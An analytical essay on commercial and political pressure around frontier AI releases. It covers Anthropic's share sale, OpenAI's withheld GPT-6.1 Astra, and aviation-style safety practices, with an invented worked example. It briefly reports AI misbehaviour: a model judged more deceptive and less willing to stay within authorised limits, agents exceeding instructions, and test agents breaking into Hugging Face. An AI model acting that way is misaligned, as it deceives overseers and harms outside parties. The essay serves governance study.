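Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The company's shares began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Several technology companies had been hurrying to go public since the summer, in what analysts quoted in WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* called "a race to reach public markets".

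Ordinary shareholders cannot vote to hurry a release at Anthropic. The founders keep control, and the public has no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value the company less because of this status. The founders' control guards against rushed releases only while the founders themselves are cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to guard its purpose.

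Contracts for computing power may put more pressure on AI companies to release systems than shareholders do. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which rents it AI chips, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That monthly payment would exceed Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $2.7 billion. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the company's total commitments at $475 billion, most of which it cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion.

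In the simple model of pressure, these commitments raise the penalty for refusing, because the bills are due whether or not a new model is on sale. But Anthropic can afford to wait a few weeks, since it can use the chips to serve customers of its existing models, its revenue has been growing very fast, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand. Waiting would be harder if growth slowed, and as a listed company Anthropic will now have analysts' forecasts to meet. Caskey and Ozel found that American companies that only just met such forecasts had more workplace injuries, although nobody has done a similar study of AI releases.

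Anthropic warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the admission is weaker evidence than it looks. The contracts and the share sale are good reasons to expect pressure, but they do not show that anybody gave in to it.

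### OpenAI's safety staff

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was also more deceptive.

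In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persist when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. Customers pay for persistence, so the quality that made the model more useful was closely connected to the one that made it unsafe. A sales team and a safety team could honestly draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

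The safety team's findings prevailed, unlike the objections of Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. The decision was not very expensive, though, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It also came when caution was popular. According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions. Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. None of this shows that the decision was insincere, but a safety team would find it much harder to prevail just after a rival had launched a better model.

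Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's standard was strict or the model was so poor that it would have failed any standard.

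Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

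Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right without seeing the messages Korbak sent. A company that shares secrets with an outside evaluator needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and a conscientious researcher can break them. Whoever was right, someone at OpenAI who finds a fault in next year's model will remember that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator, and may tell the next evaluator less.

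### Outsiders who ask for caution

The US government has also pressed for a more restricted release. On 24 June 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. The request followed talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, and reflected concern about how the model could be misused.

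Although this was a request rather than an order, OpenAI may not have felt free to decline, because it had seen four months earlier what could happen to a company that refused the government. Approving customers one at a time also lets officials grant a valuable favour, since a company that gets a strong model first has an advantage over its competitors.

The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude, while the White House offices wanted to limit how many people had access to GPT-5.6. These aims are compatible, since officials wanted more government control in both cases, but it would be misleading to describe the government as simply for or against caution. Trump has called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, dismissed such warnings as "doomsday narratives". He may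 be right, but a slowdown would also reduce Nvidia's sales.

Evaluators such as METR cannot stop a release and can only publish what they find. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated, partly from Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research, and said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's work may have prompted the statement, but the timing alone does not prove it.

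The same report shows how much an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the removal means that readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

States can press AI companies to be more careful by suing them over harm. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". If California wins, AI companies will bear more of the losses they cause, which in the simple model lowers the risk they are willing to accept. Harm can also start before a public launch. OpenAI was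 still running the agents in its own tests, so a review held only just before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Smaller research projects would continue. The company would not release new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted these steps.

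The delay is evidence against the claim that competition prevents any one company from slowing down. It is also a change from a month earlier, when Mowshowitz read the share prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic may not have wanted to worry buyers beforehand, or it may not have decided yet. Either way, it had the money by then, and new shareholders had no votes to object with.

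The training delay may have little benefit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, but six weeks at one company will probably delay the whole field by much less than six weeks. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to check for problems and fix them.

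### How these cases became public

The Pentagon dispute is the best documented of these cases because Anthropic's lawsuit made emails, memos and sworn statements public. If Anthropic had quietly dropped its two restrictions in February, the public might have learned only that the company had renewed a contract. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Some may have had none, and others may have kept theirs private.

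Companies also have good reasons to announce restraint. OpenAI gained some credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic for its delay. But companies don't announce it when they refuse testers more time. The only direct allegation of hurried testing among these cases, in the 2025 Financial Times report, came from people who had seen the work, most of whom would not give their names. The number of cases on each side is therefore poor evidence that AI companies hold models back more often than they rush them.

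A rushed release is harder to detect than a rushed flight. A crash at Aspen leaves wreckage, radar data and a voice recording, and an agency with legal powers examines them. If an AI company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, no investigator will ask about it. If a criminal exploits a weakness in the model six months later, it may be impossible to tell whether the skipped test would have found it. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers hardly appear in this record, and readers can infer little from their absence about how they make decisions.

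Dated internal records would be better evidence than any of these announcements. They would need to show when the company fixed the launch date, when testers received the final version, which tests they did not finish and who agreed to go ahead without them. A company could keep such records at almost no cost, and an outside reviewer could compare them across releases, including those that caused no trouble.

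## Making an AI release decision with the practices of other industries

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or a delegate the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or delegate can decide without the panel. The board can reverse the decision. The equivalent at an airline would be for the president to take the captain's place in deciding whether a flight departs, without needing the dispatcher's signature.

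### Who decides at the AI companies

OpenAI's panel depends on the person it advises. The company's leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. A member who advises against too many releases may not be reappointed. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review these decisions, is more independent. Altman was one of its first members but left in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. However, OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, so it may hear about a problem only from people who want the release to go ahead.

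OpenAI has introduced stronger checks on training than on release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores the results. Before a run, the training team should write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the next steps. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run alone. But the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so on paper the head of safety can stop a training run but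 not the release of the model it produces.

Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left the decision to an unnamed corporate governance body, which had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that some AI companies stop when a model crosses a danger threshold, while others add safeguards and continue. An outsider who hears that a model crossed a threshold can't tell what happened next without reading that company's policy.

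OpenAI may loosen its safeguards after a rival's careless release only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. They also tie its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company.

A company can also write its limits too late. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of any model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's early tests could not rule out that a model called Astra had already reached it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work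 on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI deserves credit for pausing on a suspicion. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as NASA normally did. But the company was also setting the requirements for a Critical model while it had one waiting, when strict limits are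 hardest to set.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but no American law sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the limits a company sets for itself now have some legal force.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to this law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The company's *Preparedness Framework* has a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company with two frameworks should check which one a failed test falls under before deciding that the failure is minor.

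The law still allows a company to change a limit just before a release. OpenAI commits to publishing important changes to its legal framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. A company with the same rule could loosen a limit one day, release the model the next and explain the change weeks later. Publishing the reasons before the release would close this gap and take almost no extra work.

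The European code requires more of the companies that sign it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that appear later. They must also explain in a report on the model why they are going ahead. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out the safety margin. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which is $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

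New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. In May 2026, President Trump dropped an order that would have created a voluntary federal review of models before release. He dropped it on the day he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead over China, according to CIO Dive. The White House's request a month later to limit the release of GPT-5.6 therefore followed no published procedure.

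SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee is punished partly because of a report, the employer faces the same heavy burden of proof as under the aviation statute AIR21. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who takes a serious concern to one should also report it to a listed recipient. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

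### A model that narrowly fails its test

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company's framework requires the model's filters to stop at least 99% of 1,000 test requests for help with a cyberattack, but fourteen get through, four more than allowed. The company's contract with a large customer requires it to deliver the model in two weeks, but the engineers need six weeks to improve the filters and test them again.

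The figures in this example are invented. If the company waits, it will deliver four weeks late, pay $20 million in damages and lose $40 million in sales to other customers. If it releases now with the weaker filters and replaces them after six weeks, the chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, or about 1.2 percentage points in total. That is an expected loss of $120 million, of which the company would bear a tenth, or $12 million, through lawsuits and lost business.

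| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Release now | Wait six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract damages and lost sales | 0 | 60 |
| Harm from an attack, company's share | 12 | 0 |
| Harm from an attack, everyone else's share | 108 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 60 |

Waiting is better overall, but the company saves $48 million by releasing. Executives who counted only the company's money could honestly decide to release, even if no one threatened them.

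The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the added risk were 0.05 percentage points a week instead of 0.2, releasing would cost $30 million in expected harm and would be the better choice. Nobody at the company could tell those two levels of risk apart. The table also leaves out what the public gains from using the model six weeks sooner, and if that is worth more than $60 million, releasing is again the better choice. A company that repeats this calculation at each release can nearly always find figures that favour going ahead, so it should do it once, when it sets the limit.

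#### Who has the last word

The company could copy OpenAI's rule for training runs and let the chief executive, the head of research and the head of safety each block a release. Only the board's safety committee could lift a block, after hearing directly from the person who imposed it. The chief executive should need the committee's consent to replace the head of safety. Otherwise, if a head of safety is replaced for blocking a release, the next one will know that they could lose the job for doing the same.

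All three probably own shares in the company, so they face the same pressure to avoid a delay that would worry investors. As with the captain and the dispatcher, this shared pressure makes requiring three signatures less effective at preventing mistakes than it seems. The committee needs at least one technical expert who owns no shares and gets the test results directly from the people who ran the tests.

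#### Whether the limit holds

The launch manager says that fourteen is just bad luck. If the filters let through exactly 1% of requests, a test would find fourteen or more about 14% of the time. But the limit requires evidence that the filters are good enough, and this test did not provide it.

Someone then suggests running the test again. If the true rate is 1.4%, a fresh set of 1,000 requests would pass about 18% of the time by chance, and the company would have a 54% chance of getting a pass within four tries. Repeating the test until it passes is like helicopter shopping, where a customer asks one pilot after another until one agrees to fly. The framework should allow a new test only after a real change to the filters, and the people deciding should see every earlier result.

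The company added a safety margin because the test might miss something, and a narrow failure doesn't remove that doubt. People may also be tempted to use the margin to excuse the failure. If the company chose 1% because it believed that 2% would be tolerable, somebody will point out that 1.4% is still inside the real limit.

#### What the evaluators know

Someone has to judge whether each of the fourteen replies gave real help to an attacker. Suppose nine clearly did and five are debatable. Evaluators who know about the contract might decide that four of the five were harmless, which would lower the count to ten and let the model pass. They could do this without lying, as the air ambulance pilot did when scoring the weather optimistically.

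Everyone in an AI company hears about the launch date, so hiding the stakes from evaluators is harder than hiding them from a helicopter pilot. The company could send the debatable replies to outside graders, mixed with replies from older models, without telling them the count so far or the limit. Executives need to know what a delay would cost, but they can learn it after the evaluators have submitted their result.

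#### What the contract says

The company should have planned for a failed safety test when it signed the contract. A clause could have postponed delivery, without the company owing damages, if the model failed a safety test that both sides knew about at signing. The customer could have kept the previous model at a discount in the meantime, and an outside evaluator could have confirmed the failure so that the company couldn't use the clause to excuse ordinary delays.

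This would make refusing easier by cutting the company's cost of waiting from $60 million to $40 million, but that is still more than its $12 million share of the expected harm. Even with the clause, waiting would be in the company's financial interest only if it had to bear at least a third of any damage.

With two weeks left, the company can still offer the customer a restricted version for a few hundred named staff, with the riskiest functions switched off. OpenAI's panel may recommend alternative conditions of this kind when safeguards fall short. The option is much safer if the framework already describes it and the restricted version has passed its own test. An arrangement that the sales team invents that week for one customer is a waiver of the framework's requirements.

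#### Who attends, and what they write down

The three people who can block the release should attend the meeting, along with the evaluators who ran the test and a colleague assigned to argue against the release. The head of sales, the customer, investors and officials should not attend, though the head of sales can send a page on what the delay would cost. The evaluators and the dissenting colleague should hand in their views before the chief executive speaks. The chair then asks each person by name whether the model is ready.

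Suppose the lead evaluator objects and all three executives still want to release. The evaluator writes the objection, and the executives answer it on the same page, explaining why they think fourteen is acceptable when the figure in their own framework is ten. They also state what would make them withdraw the model. OpenAI's legal framework similarly requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The page goes to the board committee before the release.

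The executives would find that page hard to write, because since setting the limit they have learned nothing new about the filters, only what they would lose by keeping to it. The company should hold the public release and give the customer the older model, or the restricted one if it has passed. If the fix would take a year, or if the evaluators discovered that the test was faulty, the company would have a reason to reconsider the limit. It should publish any change to the limit before the release.

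### Whether the comparison holds

Borrowing these practices makes sense only if they work in the industries they come from, and if AI companies face similar pressures and have what the practices require.

AI companies clearly face similar pressures, but nobody has shown that these have had the same effect. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the Challenger disaster, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Boeing during the 737 MAX programme. It identifies the same four conditions in each: pressure to deliver, false comfort from past successes, safety information that does not reach the people deciding, and oversight that loses its independence. It also asserts that people who urge caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger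 launch. Three of the four works it cites for this claim were published in 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is consistent with companies becoming careless, but also with companies learning. They add that people in AI know much more about these dangers than NASA's managers did. They suggest telling learning from carelessness by whether a company changes its rules in response to discoveries about safety or to competitors' actions.

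By that standard the record is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 clause on loosening safeguards was about rivals, and Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause. But OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability alarmed its testers. Three changes are too few to show a trend, and a company can learn about one danger and still grow careless about another.

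AI companies could drift faster than NASA did, because they decide more often. NASA took nearly five years to complete the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled its successor. A company that released a model every month would reach 24 uneventful releases in two years.

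The evidence that these practices work in their original industries is weaker than people who recommend them to AI companies tend to assume. Air ambulances became safer, but so did other helicopters, and no one has shown that rules against coercion prevent truck crashes. The case for most of the practices rests on a few experiments, accidents they might have prevented, and common sense. That is enough to justify a step that takes ten minutes, such as answering an objection in writing, but not enough on its own to justify an expensive new inspectorate.

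A company can also borrow the name of a practice and leave out what made it useful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes this criticism of safety cases for AI. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power work on a safety case from the start of a design until the equipment is scrapped, and change the design as they go. AI researchers have mostly used the term for an argument written once the model exists, when the main evidence is that testers found nothing wrong. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". It warns of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the criticism, since they call for a safety case before training continues.

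The last requirement is the hardest for AI companies to meet. In aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note, while each AI company sets its own limits. Aviation also has investigators with legal powers and decades of accident records. But AI companies have the important advantage that an unreleased model is usually as harmless as a parked aircraft, so they can adopt rules that require waiting whenever there is any doubt.

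People disagree about how much AI's novelty matters here. OpenAI says it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new abilities emerge at each level. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reply that AI systems "are not so novel nor resistant to assessment". Both have a point. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a new model will fail disastrously, but the organisational faults that Kroll and colleagues list, such as constant rush, short-term financial thinking and a culture of "no bad news", are the same whatever a company makes. Most of the practices in the worked example deal with those faults and don't require a theory of how the model works.

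### Outside auditors

Independent auditors could supply some of what AI companies lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors have access to staff and confidential records, and that they examine a company's decision-making as well as its models. An auditor could then check whether the evaluators in the worked example knew about the contract and how many times the company ran the test.

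The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so auditors in 2026 can catch carelessness better than deliberate concealment.

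Companies could also shop for a lenient auditor, just as a hospital can keep calling until a pilot accepts the flight. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and AI companies. They also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or may sell such services, so they could benefit from it. This is a reason to check the details, but it doesn't weaken the basic argument.

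### Setting limits without accident records

Critics of the comparison can point out that the FAA studied 62 accidents before setting its limits for air ambulances, whereas no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe to study. But a run of safe releases proves little about the next one, just as the Titan submersible's earlier dives proved little about its last. Thirty releases without a catastrophe would be statistically compatible with a risk of almost 10% per release, and the risk from the next model could be higher because each model is more capable than the last.

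Companies can still set limits on what they can measure, such as the share of dangerous requests that gets past the filters. These limits will be partly arbitrary, but so is a minimum cloud ceiling of 800 feet, which still protects pilots deciding whether to fly at night.

A weather minimum can stay the same for years because cloud at 800 feet doesn't become more dangerous, but a test limit can become outdated. A filter that stops 99% of today's attacks may stop far fewer once attackers have had time to practise. OpenAI treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users later find ways to get more out of the model. Each limit should therefore expire after a few months unless someone renews it. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold should assume that it has, as OpenAI says it already does.

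Ziosi and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to add up different kinds of risk, and deliberately offer no solutions. A model might pass every separate test by a small margin and still be too dangerous overall. A company could at least require its executives to look at all the margins together, just as an air ambulance's risk form brings together weather, fatigue and terrain.

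### Decisions without a single captain

A flight has one captain, but hundreds of people work on an AI model over many months, and it is deployed in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff may have been using the model for weeks before the chief executive decides whether to launch it publicly. After the launch, the company may add features or let customers retrain the model.

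A company can still have a final authority despite this objection. Drilling a well also involves many people and steps, and US rules still require one named person with final authority on each installation. But an AI company has to name someone for every stage and set limits for each. Outsiders know much less about internal deployment than about public releases, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect some companies have hardly any procedure for it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do harm before its public launch.

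The person with the final say over a release at an AI company also tends to run the business, whereas a ship's master has a different job from the shipowner. An AI company that wants this separation should give the go/no-go decision to someone who is not responsible for sales, and let the chief executive delay a release but not order one.

### Harm to people who never agreed

Most people whom an AI-assisted cyberattack would hurt have never bought the model or heard of the company. Like people living under a rocket's flight path, and unlike space tourists, they have not agreed to the risk, so the argument that customers consent to it does not cover them.

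A company cannot fairly decide by itself how much risk people outside it should bear, because it keeps much of the gain while they bear most of the loss. In the worked example, they bear $108 million of the $120 million in expected harm. Voters can make that choice through a legislature or a regulator. Until they do, the company should set its risk limit as though it had to pay for all the damage, and should explain the limit publicly. The strictest limit is not necessarily the fairest, because people outside the company also lose when a useful model is released late.

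### Models that nobody can recall

An airline can ground an aircraft when it discovers a fault, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly take the model offline. But some developers publish the model itself for anyone to download, and then neither they nor a regulator can get the copies back.

In the worked example, the company replaces its filters after six weeks, which limits the added chance of an attack to about 1.2%. If people could download the flawed version and used it for three years, the same weekly risk would add up to about 27%. The real figure could be lower, because defenders would fix many of the software flaws the model finds, or higher, because people with their own copy can remove its filters.

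Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop what follows, just as nobody can stop a submarine's ascent after the crew blows the ballast tanks. A developer should therefore first offer the model on its own computers for several months, and publish the weights only if that period goes well and the model passes stricter tests. As one such test, OpenAI's framework suggests that when the company plans to publish a model, its evaluators should retrain it to see what an attacker could make it do. Barkett and colleagues add that each new stage should require evidence of safety, and that whoever can halt the process should be independent of whoever wants to release the model.

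Downloadable models also have benefits, because researchers can study them and small companies can use them without depending on a supplier. Waiting a few months delays those benefits but preserves most of them.

### The less careful rival

A customer whose order is late may buy from a competitor with worse filters. Safety measures also cost money that a careless competitor can save. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

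The first reply is that one lost customer usually changes little. If the customer has 5,000 users and the rival's model already has 50 million, its switch adds 0.01% to the rival's users and barely affects the chance that somebody misuses the rival's model. But releasing the flawed model gives every attacker another tool. This reply is weaker if the customer would use the model for something dangerous, or if many customers leave and their money pays for the rival's next model.

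The company can also tell others why it refused to release a model, as a careful air ambulance operator does after turning down a flight. If its filters failed against a certain kind of request, a rival's may fail too. It could send the result to its competitors and the government without publishing details that would help attackers. A rival that released a model after such a warning would find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

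Common limits would address the problem more directly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* reports that in late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Both plans could also favour the companies that write the standards, and neither binds a developer that stays outside. Shipping became safer partly because the same convention applied to competing fleets. Until AI has a comparable convention, a cautious company will sometimes lose business to a reckless one.

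### Which practices fit

The practices that fit best are those that deal with people in an office and do not depend on the technology.

| Practice | Use in an AI release |
|---|---|
| Written answers to objections, sent upwards before the release | Carries over as it is |
| Asking each person by name | Carries over as it is |
| Keeping customers and sales staff out of the meeting | Carries over as it is |
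| Contracts that make a safety delay cheap | Carries over, with a test that both sides know when they sign |
| Numerical limits fixed in advance | Needs limits on test results, with a margin and an expiry date |
| Hiding the stakes | Works for the people grading the tests, but not for the executives |
| One final authority | Needs a named person at every stage, who does not run the business |
| Telling the next operator about a refusal | Needs a secure way for rivals to share failed tests |
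| Grounding after an accident | Works only for models that stay on the company's computers |
| Passengers' consent | Does not fit, because most of the people at risk are not customers |
| The captain's right to break rules in an emergency | Does not fit |

A captain can break rules in an emergency because an aircraft in trouble can't stop in the air, and following a rule might kill everyone on board. A chief executive may want the same power when a rival has just released a better model, but a company can always wait another day to release its own. If the company discovers a danger in a model that people are already using, it may have to act within minutes. Its rules can let staff switch the model off without letting anyone skip a test.
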